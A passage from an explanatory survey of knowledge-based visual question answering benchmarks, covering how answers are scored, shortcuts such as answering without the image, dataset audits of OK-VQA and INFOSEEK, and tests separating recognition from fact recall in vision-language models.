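Chen and colleagues took the aliases for the generated questions from Wikidata, an average of 4.5 per question. The human-written questions have an average of 2.4 references. Answers that are dates have a one-year tolerance because sources often give only estimated dates for historical events.

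The overlap between two ranges is the length they share divided by the total length they cover. The ranges 9–10 cm and 9–11 cm share 1 cm and cover 2 cm, so their overlap is 50%, which counts as correct. The ranges 10–12 cm and 9–11 cm also share 1 cm but cover 3 cm, so their overlap is 33%.

These rules help explain why PaLM could guess some numbers without seeing the images. For one question about the length of a bird in centimetres, any value from 120 to 170 is marked correct. By contrast, someone who knows only the century a church was built in has about a 3% chance of guessing a year that is marked correct.

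The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on unseen questions and unseen entities. This mean falls further below the ordinary average when the two scores are further apart. On the generated questions, PaLI-X scored 23.5 and 20.8, so its overall score was 2 × 23.5 × 20.8 / (23.5 + 20.8) = 22.1, almost the same as the ordinary average. On the human-written questions, PaLI-17B scored 13.3 and 5.9, so its overall score was 8.2, while the ordinary average would be 9.6.

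### Right answers that string matching rejects

Text matching worked well enough when models chose from a list of answers taken from the training data, because those answers already had the right form. Models that write freely can give a correct answer in words that no annotator used. For example, a model might correctly answer a question about when Dominus Flevit was built with "The church was built in 1955", but that sentence is not among the reference answers.

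For this reason, researchers usually prompt models to give short answers. Chen and colleagues ended BLIP2's prompt with "Short answer:" and used a setting that favours shorter outputs. The five worked examples given to PaLM also showed it the expected form. Such steps can raise a score without adding any knowledge, so two scores for the same model may differ only because of the prompt. Pushing for brevity may also make a model's answers too vague.

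Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) argue in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* that researchers should change how answers are scored rather than the style of the models' answers. They examined 400 answers from two models, BLIP-2 and PromptCap, that scored below 0.5 on VQA accuracy even though at least four out of five people had judged each one correct. A quarter of the answers came from OK-VQA and the rest from datasets that need less outside knowledge.

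| Why the answer failed to match | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several good answers | 34.25% | What are the sticks for? "balance", "pushing" |
| Too much or too little detail, or too many words | 27.75% | Where is the hydrant? "on the right", "right" |
| Synonyms or near-synonyms | 21.0% | What is the setting? "field", "grassland" |
| Poor question or very general answer | 18.0% | How many sheep are there? "many" |
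| The people were wrong to accept the answer | 8.25% | |
| Same word in another form | 5.75% | "rectangle", "rectangular" |
| Broader or narrower term | 5.0% | "playing wii", "playing video games" |
| The model answered "unknown" | 3.75% | |
| Unclear which object the question means | 2.0% | "billboard", "street sign" |

Stemming like OK-VQA's would help mainly with the 5.75% of answers that differ only in form. Scoring the largest group properly would take more reference answers or a judge who understands the question. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* gives an OK-VQA example in which a model answered "forest" to a question about where elephants come from. The researchers thought the answer could be valid, but it scored 0 because it was not among the references.

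These shares describe only answers on which people and string matching disagreed, so they do not show how often string matching is wrong overall. Some of the accepted answers are also poor evidence of knowledge. For example, "many" is a fair reply to a question about a large flock of sheep, but it does not show that the model can count.

String matching rejects more correct answers when a question has fewer reference answers. Jain and colleagues built S3VQA, a dataset with exactly one reference per question, and their system scored 23.3 on it and 30.5 on a subset of OK-VQA. They attribute the lower score to stricter scoring. S3VQA's answers are also longer, averaging 2.8 words against 1.3 for OK-VQA, which makes an exact match less likely, and its questions may be harder.

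### Word overlap and learned judges

Counting shared words is one way to loosen exact matching. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. *CFMatch* (2024) gives the example of a seven-word reference, "World Health Organization global public health leader", and the answer "WHO global leader". Only "global" and "leader" match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.4. The answer would count as right with a threshold of 0.3 but wrong with a threshold of 0.5.

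No threshold solves the problem, because F1 gives every word equal weight. If the reference is "Lake Como" and the model answers "Lake Garda", precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5, which is higher than the score for the correct description of the World Health Organization.

A learned judge is a model trained to decide whether two answers mean the same. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) introduced BEM (BERT matching), which receives the question, the reference and the model's answer. BEM was trained on many pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or not. It assessed question-answering systems significantly better than exact match or F1 did, including systems absent from its training data. *CFMatch* also reports that learned judges agree with people best, but warns about those trained only on answers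 from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Those answers come from text passages, so a judge trained on them may do less well on answers about photographs.

*Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) checked BEM on a dataset that resembles INFOSEEK, with questions about detailed properties of particular species and landmarks. BEM and an expert who could read the question and the relevant Wikipedia page judged the same answers from a user study, and they agreed on 96%. BEM was stricter in 3% of cases and the expert in 1%, so using BEM would lower the overall score by about two points. This is good agreement for factual questions with short answers, but the answers came from people, and a model's long or hedged answers may be harder to judge. *Encyclopedic VQA* also tried exact matching, with some leeway for numbers, and found that it did not work well with a single reference answer.

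### Language models as judges

Mañas and colleagues used a general language model as the judge and did no extra training. Their method, LAVE, works as follows:

1. The judge receives instructions, eight worked examples, the question, the reference answers and the model's answer. It does not see the image.
2. It writes a short justification and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3. The middle rating is for incomplete answers and ambiguous questions.
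3. The score is s = (r − 1)/2, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

LAVE also removes references that are less than a quarter as common as the most common one. This removes odd answers when ten people have replied, but it has no effect on OK-VQA. With five annotators, the widest possible split is four to one, and the single answer is kept because it is exactly a quarter as common as the other.

To test LAVE, Mañas and colleagues collected human judgements of about 22,000 answers that four models gave to questions from three datasets, including OK-VQA. Five people marked each answer right or wrong after seeing the image and the question, but not the reference answers. LAVE's scores followed the human judgements significantly more closely than VQA accuracy did, whether the judge was Flan-T5, Vicuna or GPT-3.5. LAVE also gave credit for most of the correct answers that VQA accuracy had missed.

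Measures that compare the general meaning of two texts did worse than VQA accuracy. They tend to treat "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" as nearly the same, although the question may be about that difference.

People did not agree closely with one another either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 62.0, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Mañas and colleagues found on inspection that many answers and some questions were ambiguous, so a judge that matched these people perfectly would reproduce some arbitrary decisions. The judges also did worse on questions with only two possible answers, such as yes or no, which needed a separate set of worked examples.

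When a language model judges answers on a test of knowledge, the main risk is that it gives too much credit to vague ones. "Playing video games" is a reasonable answer about a photograph of someone playing on a Wii, and a judge that accepts it is more accurate than string matching. But INFOSEEK is meant to test specific knowledge, so giving "lake" half a mark when the reference is "Lake Como" would reward a model for something anyone can see in the picture. How the judge treats such cases depends on its instructions and worked examples, so its scores are hard to interpret without them.

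### How high could a person score?

Because annotators disagree and references are incomplete, a well-informed person would not score 100 on these datasets. People score about 83 on the original VQA dataset. On FVQA they average 77.99, with 80.58 on questions about objects, 68.23 on actions and 52.70 on scenes. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores on scenes and actions partly to answers that people can phrase in different ways. The lenient 0.9 threshold raised the overall human score only to 82.47, so most of the remaining errors are not close synonyms. They may be other reasonable answers or real mistakes.

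For A-OKVQA's direct answers, Whitehouse and colleagues' estimate of human agreement, 57.29, describes a typical person and is not an upper limit for a model. If five annotators give one answer, three give another and two give a third, each of the five matches four others and scores 1, each of the three matches two others and scores 0.67, and each of the two matches one other and scores 0.33. The average person scores 0.77, but a model that gives the most popular answer scores 1. A model can therefore beat the typical person by learning which answers people usually give, even if it knows no more than they do.

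The highest possible score on OK-VQA is close to 100. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* found only 112 of the 9,009 training questions where no two annotators gave the same answer. The best possible score on each of those is 0.6 out of 1 by the averaged formula. If the test questions are similar, a model that always gave the annotators' most common answer would score about 99.5. A person who knew every fact would score much lower, because many of their correct answers would be worded differently from the annotators' answers.

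On INFOSEEK, the highest achievable score depends mainly on errors in the reference answers. About 5% of the human-written answers that experts checked were wrong, so a system that answered every question correctly would lose up to five points. It would lose more if it gave correct names that are missing from the list of aliases.

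## Questions answerable without the image, without knowledge or by guessing

A correct answer earns the same marks however the model reached it. To check for shortcuts, researchers withhold something a question is supposed to require, such as the picture or a search engine, and count how many answers are still correct. A question that can be answered without the withheld item can still be useful. For example, naming the man who betrayed Jesus without seeing the accompanying picture doesn't show an ability to recognise people, but it does show knowledge of the fact.

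### Answering without the image

Marino and colleagues' question-only baseline scored 14.93 on OK-VQA in 2019. Large language models do better because they already have knowledge from earlier training. Chen and colleagues gave PaLM the questions from several datasets without the images, and Schwenk and colleagues did the same with GPT-3 on A-OKVQA. The last column of the table gives the best score each group lists for a system that used the image.

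| Dataset | Language model | Score without the image | Best score with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, second version | PaLM | 43.0 | 86.1 |
| OK-VQA | PaLM | 23.8 | 66.1 |
| A-OKVQA, direct answer | GPT-3 | 11.5 | 40.7 |
| INFOSEEK, human-written | PaLM | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| ViQuAE | PaLM | 31.5 | 22.1 |

On OK-VQA, PaLM reached more than a third of the best score without the image. Some of the questions can be answered from the text alone, such as "Pigeons are also known as what?", an example given by Jain and colleagues. Others are worded so that few answers make sense, such as a question about which days people visit a building.

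The T5 model that Lin and Byrne trained on OK-VQA gained about 13 points when it also received the names of the objects in the picture. This gain is a cleaner measure of what the picture adds than the 42-point gap between PaLM and the best OK-VQA system, because those two systems differ in many other ways.

ViQuAE is the only dataset in the table on which the language model beat the systems that used the image. Its roughly 3,600 questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and often contain clues that identify their subject, such as a mention of the 30 pieces of silver in a question about Jesus. They average 12.4 words, compared with 7.8 for INFOSEEK's human-written questions, which leaves more room for such clues.

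PaLM is a much larger model than the system it beat, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that ViQuAE's pictures are useless. A system with PaLM's memory and access to the pictures might well have beaten both. PaLM's 31.5% is also good evidence of knowledge, since answering obscure trivia questions requires it. But ViQuAE is a weak test of whether a model can get from a picture to a fact.

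Subtracting the question-only score from the full score is a poor correction because it treats a correct answer as a guess whenever the model could have guessed it. A model that recognises a church and knows when Christians hold services will answer "Sunday", and so will a model that guesses. A better method is to look separately at the questions a model gets wrong without the image. If it gets them right with the image, the picture must have contributed something.

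*HumanVQA* (2026) uses this method on 960 multiple-choice questions, with models that include LLaVA-1.5 and several GPT and Gemini systems. The models chose the correct option for 49–60% of the questions without the image and 57–94% with it. The weakest model therefore gained at most about 8 points from the image, and the strongest at least 34. Each model missed between 317 and 498 questions without the image, and the researchers repeated their analysis on those questions alone. In the test without the image, most models received only the text, but those that cannot run without an image received a plain gray one.

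### Knowledge that most adults have

Chen and colleagues also checked which questions require a search engine. They took 500 random questions from OK-VQA and found that average adults could answer 70.8% of them without one, compared with 4.4% for INFOSEEK. With a sample of that size, the OK-VQA figure could be about four points too high or too low by chance.

Marino and colleagues describe OK-VQA as "Manually filtered to ensure all questions require outside knowledge". Outside knowledge includes many facts that most people already know. For example, a photograph of a church doesn't show that Christians worship on Sundays, so a system that didn't know this could only guess.

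Common knowledge is different from specialist knowledge, and a high score based on it supports a narrower conclusion. If the sample represents the whole dataset, a model that answered every OK-VQA question an average adult can answer, and missed all the others, would score about 71. That is more than PaLI-X's 66.1, so a model could score in the sixties without knowing any of the specialist facts in OK-VQA. PaLI-X scored 10.8 on INFOSEEK's human-written questions, where common knowledge rarely helps.

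Common facts also appear in so many texts that most large language models have probably learned them. A test of such facts therefore does little to distinguish recent models by their knowledge, but it may still distinguish them by how well they recognize what an image shows or connect it to a question.

Which of the two kinds a question belongs to also depends on who answers it, so the 70.8% reflects the people as well as the questions. One OK-VQA question asks for an animal's phylum, which a biology student could answer at once and many other adults could not. People who grew up far from any church might have to look up the day of worship.

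### Guessing from frequent answers

The simplest way to guess, giving the most common answer in the training data, mostly fails on the newer datasets. Always giving the most common answer to similarly worded questions scores 32.1 on the second version of VQA, but at most 3.2 on INFOSEEK. On A-OKVQA's direct-answer test, always giving the single most common answer scores 1.26.

Jain and colleagues also object that 48.9% of the answers in OK-VQA's test set appear in its training set. Marino and colleagues' filter, which removed questions whose answers were too common, doesn't prevent this overlap because it limits only how often an answer occurs in total. If "winter" were the answer to three training questions and two test questions, it would pass the filter and still appear in both sets.

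When training and test answers overlap, a system can treat the test as a choice from a list, as MUTAN and BAN did with the 2,000 most common training answers. The list alone helps only a little, since a random pick from it would be right about once in 2,000 attempts. To do better, a system has to use the question or the picture, and it risks learning to associate certain words with certain answers.

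Some overlap between training and test answers is also harmless, because two questions can share an answer without testing the same fact. "Wood" could be the right answer to a training question about a boat and a test question about a violin, and a model that learned the first fact would still need to know the second.

Jain and colleagues tested how much BLOCK, a conventional VQA model that picks from a list of frequent training answers, relied on that list. It scored 24.12 on the 2,640 OK-VQA questions they had annotated, where 42.1% of test answers also appear in the training data. On S3VQA, the dataset they built, the overlap is only 11.6%, and BLOCK scored close to zero. This suggests that much of its OK-VQA score depended on familiar answers, although S3VQA is also scored more strictly.

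A-OKVQA has a larger overlap, at 87.6% for the validation questions and 82.7% for the test questions. That difference may be one reason models score higher on the validation questions.

### Options that match the picture

Multiple choice lets a model pick the option that best matches the image, a shortcut that doesn't exist when it has to write its own answer. Schwenk and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and places an image close to text that describes it. They gave CLIP only the photograph and the four options, without the question, and it picked the option whose vector was closest to the photograph's. The first column below is for CLIP as released, and the second is for a version with a small extra network trained on A-OKVQA.

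| Percentage of test questions correct | CLIP as released | With training on A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 30.58 | 38.58 |
| Image and options | 53.94 | 50.09 |
| Image, question and options | 45.72 | 51.01 |

On A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions, random choice scored 25.36% and choosing the most common answer scored 30.33%. CLIP did far better than either without being given the question. This is probably because the correct option tends to name something in the scene, while the wrong ones often don't. If the photograph shows a street full of motorcycles and only one option is "motorcycle", the question adds little information.

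CLIP's score fell by eight points when it also received the question, but this does not mean that the questions are misleading. CLIP as released cannot combine a question with a picture, so Schwenk and colleagues added the two vectors and chose the option closest to the sum. Adding the vector for "What does the man who sits have trouble doing?" pulls the sum towards options related to those words, whether or not those options answer the question. After training, adding the question raised the score by less than one point.

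CLIP's score of 53.94%, from pictures and options alone, is also slightly higher than GPV-2's 53.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPV-2, which did not choose among the options directly. Even so, a multiple-choice score of about 54% on A-OKVQA is no evidence that a model understood the questions. GPT-4o's score of about 90% is much harder to explain this way, although a newer image model might do better than CLIP without the questions.

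CLIP could rarely answer from the image alone once Schwenk and colleagues removed the answer options, scoring 2.29 on direct answers. ClipCap, which also had the question and could write freely, scored 25.90.

CLIP still needs knowledge to answer these questions. To match a photograph with the word "dentist" or "1950s", it must have learned what those things look like. The image-only result shows that a model can often choose the right answer without seeing the question, so A-OKVQA's multiple-choice format is a weak test of reasoning about a scene.

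### Faulty questions

Some items measure little of a model's world knowledge because the question is unsuitable or the reference answer is wrong. The examples Jain and colleagues give make their classification of OK-VQA easier to judge.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object, then use an outside fact | 18% | How many chromosomes do these creatures have? |
| Read text in the picture | 7% | Which of these streets is famous for theater? |
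| Opinion or speculation | 12% | Can you guess the celebration where the people are enjoying? |
| No clear pattern | 63% | If wearing proper glasses what might this picture do? |

The opinion questions are the clearest problem. Several celebrations might fit a photograph of a party, so a model scores by matching the annotators' guesses. The reading questions are less clear-cut. Jain and colleagues say these need only the text in the picture, but someone who reads two street signs still has to know which street has the theatres. Jain and colleagues also count "Which breed of dog is it?" as answerable from the image alone, although naming a breed requires having learned what it looks like. Their count may therefore overstate how many questions need no outside knowledge.

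Reichman, Sundar and colleagues reviewed and repaired OK-VQA in *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2.0* (2023). They concluded that 41.4% of the dataset needed correction and 10.6% needed to be removed, which left fewer than half of the original questions unchanged. That is far more revision than one would expect for a dataset that had already been checked manually, but an item that needs correcting does not necessarily have a wrong answer.

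Reichman and colleagues then retrained leading models on the corrected dataset, OK-VQA 2.0. The main change was that KAT (Knowledge Augmented Transformer), which supplies a language model with outside knowledge, extended its relative lead. For the original dataset, the Allen Institute for AI's *Submitting to the leaderboard* lists scores of 54.41 for KAT, 41.37 for MAVEx and 38.90 for KRISP, the latter two being earlier systems.

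If faulty questions had been hiding some of the difference between systems, correcting them should widen the lead, because a better model gets no credit for a right answer when the reference answer is wrong. But the models were also trained on corrected examples, so KAT may have gained more than the others from better training data, and the corrected test may have played a smaller part.

A-OKVQA's errors have been studied less systematically. Zhang and colleagues found some by looking at training questions where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotation. In one, the annotated answer is "water", but the fridge in the photograph contains beer. They removed all the questions where GPT-4o and the annotation disagreed from the data they used. This gets rid of wrong annotations, but also of questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which are likely to be among the hardest, so it would not be a good way to clean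 a test set.

### Select, substitute, search

Jain and colleagues' own remedy was to keep to one kind of question, in which the picture identifies a thing and an outside source supplies a fact about it. They describe three steps for answering such a question, which give S3VQA its name. For the elephant question from their OK-VQA annotations, "What is this animal poached for?", the steps are:

1. **Select** the words in the question that refer to something in the picture, here "this animal".
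2. **Substitute** the name of that thing, "elephant", to make a question that no longer needs the picture: what is an elephant poached for?
3. **Search** for the new question on the web and extract the answer, "tusk", from the results.

In their system, language models choose the words to replace and pick a name from a list of detected objects. Google then returns ten short passages, and another language model finds the answer in them. On the annotated OK-VQA questions, the system chose the right words for 67.2% of questions and the right name for 55.1%, and it scored 30.5 on the final answers.

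Rewriting the questions raised the score of a version of the system that picks from a fixed list of answers, from 18.07 with the original questions to 28.57 with the system's own rewrites and 33.55 with questions rewritten by people. Searching for "this animal" returns passages about any animal, so the system gained a great deal from knowing which one. BLOCK, which does not search, gained less than two points from the human rewriting.

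The questions remain hard even when they are rewritten correctly. When people rewrote the questions and the system read the search results with the best language model Jain and colleagues tried, the version of the system that writes its own answers scored 37.6. So even when the rewritten question named the right subject, such as elephants, the system usually failed to give the reference answer.

S3VQA has 7,515 questions of this kind. To create them, Jain and colleagues started with an object in a photograph, such as a peacock, and its broader category, "bird". Software generated questions from the Wikipedia article on peacocks, kept those that named the animal, and replaced "a peacock" with "this bird". People then removed any question that was not factual or that could be answered from the picture alone.

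The procedure guards against opinion questions and repeated answers, but it has no check for questions that a model can answer without the picture. S3VQA's questions average 12.7 words, slightly more than ViQuAE's, and each began as a complete question about a named thing, so the remaining words may often reveal what that thing is. Running PaLM or a newer language model on the questions alone would show how often this happens, but Jain and colleagues report no such test. Schwenk and colleagues also criticize S3VQA's questions for usually needing only one lookup and little reasoning, though this matters less in a test of knowledge, as with FVQA.

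### An audit of INFOSEEK

INFOSEEK avoids most of these shortcuts, but unclear questions and unsupported answers are a bigger problem for it. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed et al., 2026) used language models to audit INFOSEEK's generated questions.

Ma and colleagues found no support in the matching Wikipedia article for about 22% of the answers. For example, the reference answer for the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial is 10 feet, but the article gives no elevation. Such mismatches arise because the generated answers come from Wikidata. The 22% figure may be too high, because Ma and colleagues used a version of the knowledge base released by other researchers, which may be missing some text, and their checkers may have overlooked some answers. Chen and colleagues had found 97% of the answers in the articles, but their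 filter looked for matching text, so a number could pass because it appeared in an unrelated sentence.

An expected answer that the article doesn't support is mainly a problem for retrieval systems, which can find the right article, read it correctly and still be marked wrong. A model that answers from its weights may have learned the memorial's elevation from another source, so the question is still a fair test of its knowledge, though harder than intended.

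Ambiguity affects both kinds of system. The audit classed 47% of the questions as ambiguous, most often because they don't specify how precisely to name a place. Asked "In which country or region does this animal live?", a model could reasonably answer "North America" when the reference is "United States". Others don't specify which property to give, such as whether a plant's size is its height or its width.

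Ma and colleagues removed questions that had no support, corrected answers that contradicted the article and added missing details to unclear questions. They kept 58,285 of 71,335 questions. They then compared the scores of the same unchanged systems on the original and repaired versions of 1,924 questions. Two people who had the right article answered 91.5% of a sample of the repaired questions correctly.

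| Score out of 100 | Original questions | Repaired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 |
| CoMeM | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL on its own | 21.4 | 28.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 on its own | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The first five systems retrieve text from Wikipedia. IBA overtook ReflectiVA and came close to Wiki-PRF, which had led IBA by more than ten points. IBA is the researchers' own system, from *Ground Then Rank*, so caution about a repair that favours it is reasonable. But EchoSight, built by another group, gained almost as much.

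Qwen2.5-VL's seven-point gain is the most relevant to parametric knowledge because the model had no access to articles. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the original test had missed about a quarter of its score on the repaired one. The gain came from questions answered with names and other words, where its score rose from 22.9 to 31.0. Clearer questions seem to matter more than corrected answers. When EchoSight had found the right article, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% on items where only the question had been edited, and stayed nearly the same where only the answer had been. A clearer question may also contain a hint, and Ma and colleagues checked their edits for this.

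In their audit, Ma and colleagues also object that INFOSEEK's photographs usually show one prominent thing, so a system can match the whole picture to an article without working out what the question refers to. To test this, they placed a second picture beside the original, adding a phrase such as "on the right" to the question if both showed the same kind of thing. The share of questions for which the first article retrieved was correct fell from about 43% to 14.7% with a second picture of the same kind, 20.4% with one of a different kind, and 26.2% with a blank panel. Much of the drop therefore comes from the unusual layout, which disrupts a retrieval system that compares whole images, and only the rest from uncertainty about which thing the question means.

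## Telling failure to recognise from failure to recall

Ignoring correct guesses, a model's score on a benchmark like INFOSEEK is the share of things it recognises multiplied by the share of those for which it recalls the right fact. Researchers can't tell from the score alone which share is low, so they need a second measurement. They can tell the model what the picture shows, so that it only has to recall the fact, or they can ask it to name the thing and keep only the questions where the name is right. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that a model recalls a fact as well from a picture as from a name, which is false for many models.

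### INFOSEEK with the entity supplied

In INFOSEEK's With-KB condition, Chen and colleagues split the work between two models. The first, a version of CLIP trained further on INFOSEEK, turns the photograph and question into one vector, turns the title and picture of each of 100,000 Wikipedia entries into a vector in the same way, and picks the five closest entries. The closest entry was the correct entity for 22.2% of the questions.

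The second model answers the question. In one version, PaLM receives the name of CLIP's first choice (for example, "This is Dominus Flevit") and answers from its weights. In the other, a much smaller model, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), reads the first 20 passages of each of the five Wikipedia articles and writes an answer. In an oracle test, Chen and colleagues gave FiD the correct entity instead of CLIP's choices.

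| Score out of 100 | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| PaLI-X, answering from its weights | 22.1 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, then PaLM from memory | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| CLIP, then FiD reading Wikipedia | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Correct entity, then FiD reading Wikipedia | 52.0 | 45.6 |

Supplying the correct entity raised FiD's score by about 33 points on the generated questions and 27 on the human-written ones, so this pipeline lost more than half of its possible score by misidentifying entities. This oracle test does not measure recall, because FiD had an article to read. The matching test for recall would give PaLM the correct name and no article, but Chen and colleagues list no score for it.

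The pipeline scores higher than the product of its recognition and reading accuracies. If FiD had answered 52% of questions correctly when CLIP's first choice was right and none otherwise, it would have scored 0.222 × 52 = 11.5 on the generated questions, but it scored 19.3. Some of the difference probably comes from the other four articles, which may include the right one. A wrong article can also contain the right answer. For example, two churches in Jerusalem share a city and a country. CLIP may also do best on famous entities, whose questions may be easier.

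Models are less likely to get dates right through such luck. On the validation questions about entities in the training set, CLIP with PaLM got 12.5% of the dates right and PaLI-X got 7.7%. Since CLIP named only about a fifth of the entities correctly, PaLM probably gave the right date for roughly half of the correctly named ones. On questions answered with names and other words, PaLI-X got 30.0% right and CLIP with PaLM got 21.7%. Reading helped most on the human-written questions, which ask for rarer details. FiD scored 21.5 on dates and 25.6 on numbers in that set, compared with 14.6 and 21.3 for PaLM.

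Even with the correct entity, FiD missed about half of the questions, for several reasons:

- FiD's language model is small, with 660 million parameters, and it trained on only 12,800 INFOSEEK examples.
- Each passage, together with the question, has at most 192 tokens (pieces of words). If the oracle test kept the limit of 20 passages, FiD saw fewer than 4,000 tokens of the article and missed any answer further down.
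- INFOSEEK's scoring rejects a correct answer whose wording is not among the listed aliases.
- Many generated questions are unclear or have an answer that the article does not support, according to the 2026 audit.

Unsupported answers cannot explain the score of 45.6 on the human-written questions, because annotators copied the answers from the articles. More than half of those answers are dates or numbers, which are hard to get exactly right. The 52.0 is therefore an upper limit only for this reader with these questions and scoring rules, and a better reader could exceed it.

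### Famous and little-known entities

Chen and colleagues also sorted the questions by how often people viewed the entity's Wikipedia article in 2022. The pipelines beat PaLI-17B by a wide margin on the most popular entities but lost to it by a wide margin on the least popular, even though PaLI-17B had no access to Wikipedia.

PaLI-17B's advantage over the pipeline was largest on geographical questions, such as which continent a building is on. Chen and colleagues attribute this to visual clues that let a model answer without identifying the building. The pipeline first selects Wikipedia entries, so if CLIP picks the wrong building, the second model answers about that building. Better memory for obscure places would be a surprising explanation, since the pipeline can look them up.

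Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, observed a similar effect with photographs of people. Models sometimes did better with the picture than with the name, for example when a French national team uniform suggested that an athlete spoke French. So PaLI-17B's lead on little-known entities is weak evidence that it stores rare facts. Comparing scores only on dates, which are harder to guess, would be a better test.

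### Supplying the name to recent models

In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma and colleagues ran a fuller oracle test on 21 recent models. Their benchmark, VC-VQA, includes 10,000 questions about pictures of several people or things. Each question describes one of them by appearance and asks for a fact about it. The models answered with the picture alone, then with the names of the relevant entities, and then with the Wikipedia sentence that contains the answer.

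| Percentage correct | Picture and question | With the names | With the answer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.8 | 77.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17.8 | 55.5 | 82.2 |

When given the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B did almost as well as when given the answer. They evidently had nearly all of these facts in their weights, and most of their errors came from getting from the picture to the fact. The two smallest models gained another 16 to 27 points from the answer sentence, so they lacked more of the facts or could not recall them.

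GPT-5.4's 53-point gain may overstate how poorly it recognises things. Some of the photographs come from CelebTo, a collection of pictures of celebrities together, and OpenAI's models sometimes refuse to identify people. Supplying the name would remove the reason to refuse.

Telling a model the name of the thing in the picture can help for two reasons. The model may have failed to recognise the thing, or it may have recognised it but been unable to get from the picture to the fact. An evaluator has to ask the model for the name first to tell these cases apart.

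### The same fact asked by name and by picture

*Too Late to Recall* (December 2025) separates the two failures in 14 multimodal models with 7 to 124 billion parameters. The researchers took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about the entities shown, such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?" Each model first had to name the entity, and the researchers discarded the question if the name was wrong. The model then answered the question from the picture, and the language model it was built on answered the same question from the entity's name, both in one to five words. Testing continued until each pair of models had answered 1,000 questions.

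Some models, such as GPT-4o, learned from images and text together and have no separate language model, so the researchers compared each of these with itself. The last two columns below are from a second run, in which the models wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

| Percentage correct | From the name | From the picture | From the name, reasoning first | From the picture, reasoning first |
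|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Eleven of the 14 models scored lower when answering from the picture. The four LLaVA models lost 36–44% of their language model's score, and the two Pixtral models lost 12% and 18%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick lost about 5%, or three to four points, which could partly be chance with 1,000 questions. The two Gemma 3 models lost nothing, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained four points.

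Every model in this test had just named the entity correctly, so none was failing to recognise it. A model can therefore know a fact and recognise its subject in a picture, but still fail to recall the fact when shown that picture.

The design has some weaknesses. Each model answered only questions about entities it could name, so scores in different rows are not comparable. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41 on the questions selected for LLaVA-MORE and 36 on those selected for Llama-3.2-Vision. The filter also discarded some entities that a model had recognised but named in different words or less precisely than the reference, as when one model answered "Jackson County" for City Point, Wisconsin. Training a language model to accept images also changes its weights, so a LLaVA model may have lost some facts that the original language model still has.

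Cohen and colleagues avoid this last problem by asking the same multimodal model about an entity by name and from a picture. Their dataset, PopVQA, pairs 15,395 popular people, landmarks, paintings and logos with questions such as "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" They kept only the entities that a model could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly from the name and 27.6% from the picture, so forgetting during training cannot be the main explanation. The gap was 12.1 points for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B and 4.3 for Qwen2-VL.

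*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* reports the largest gap. The researchers tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families on pictures of common objects, dishes and landmarks. They kept a question only if the model could identify the picture and answer when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer from a meaningless picture. The models answered 84.7% of the remaining questions from the name and 42.05% from the picture.

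The selection of questions probably enlarges this gap. The model had to answer each question correctly when given the name, but not when given only the picture, so facts it produces only some of the time raise its score with the name relative to its score with the picture. The researchers also tested sums such as "the digit in the image + 17". The models scored 98.66% when the digit was in the text and 31.28% when it was in the picture, which shows that the difficulty extends beyond facts about the world to other uses of what a model has recognised.

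A simpler method skips the naming step. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents each of 500 questions in two forms, one with a picture and one in text only. For example, the picture form of one question asks when the animated series featuring "this train" first came out, and the text form names the train, Thomas. GPT-4o scored 77.6% on the text questions and 67.6% on those with pictures, while Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 62.0% to 37.0%. Each drop combines failures to recognise the subject with failures to recall the fact when the subject is pictured rather than named, so it is an upper limit on either.

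### Why a picture can make a fact harder to recall

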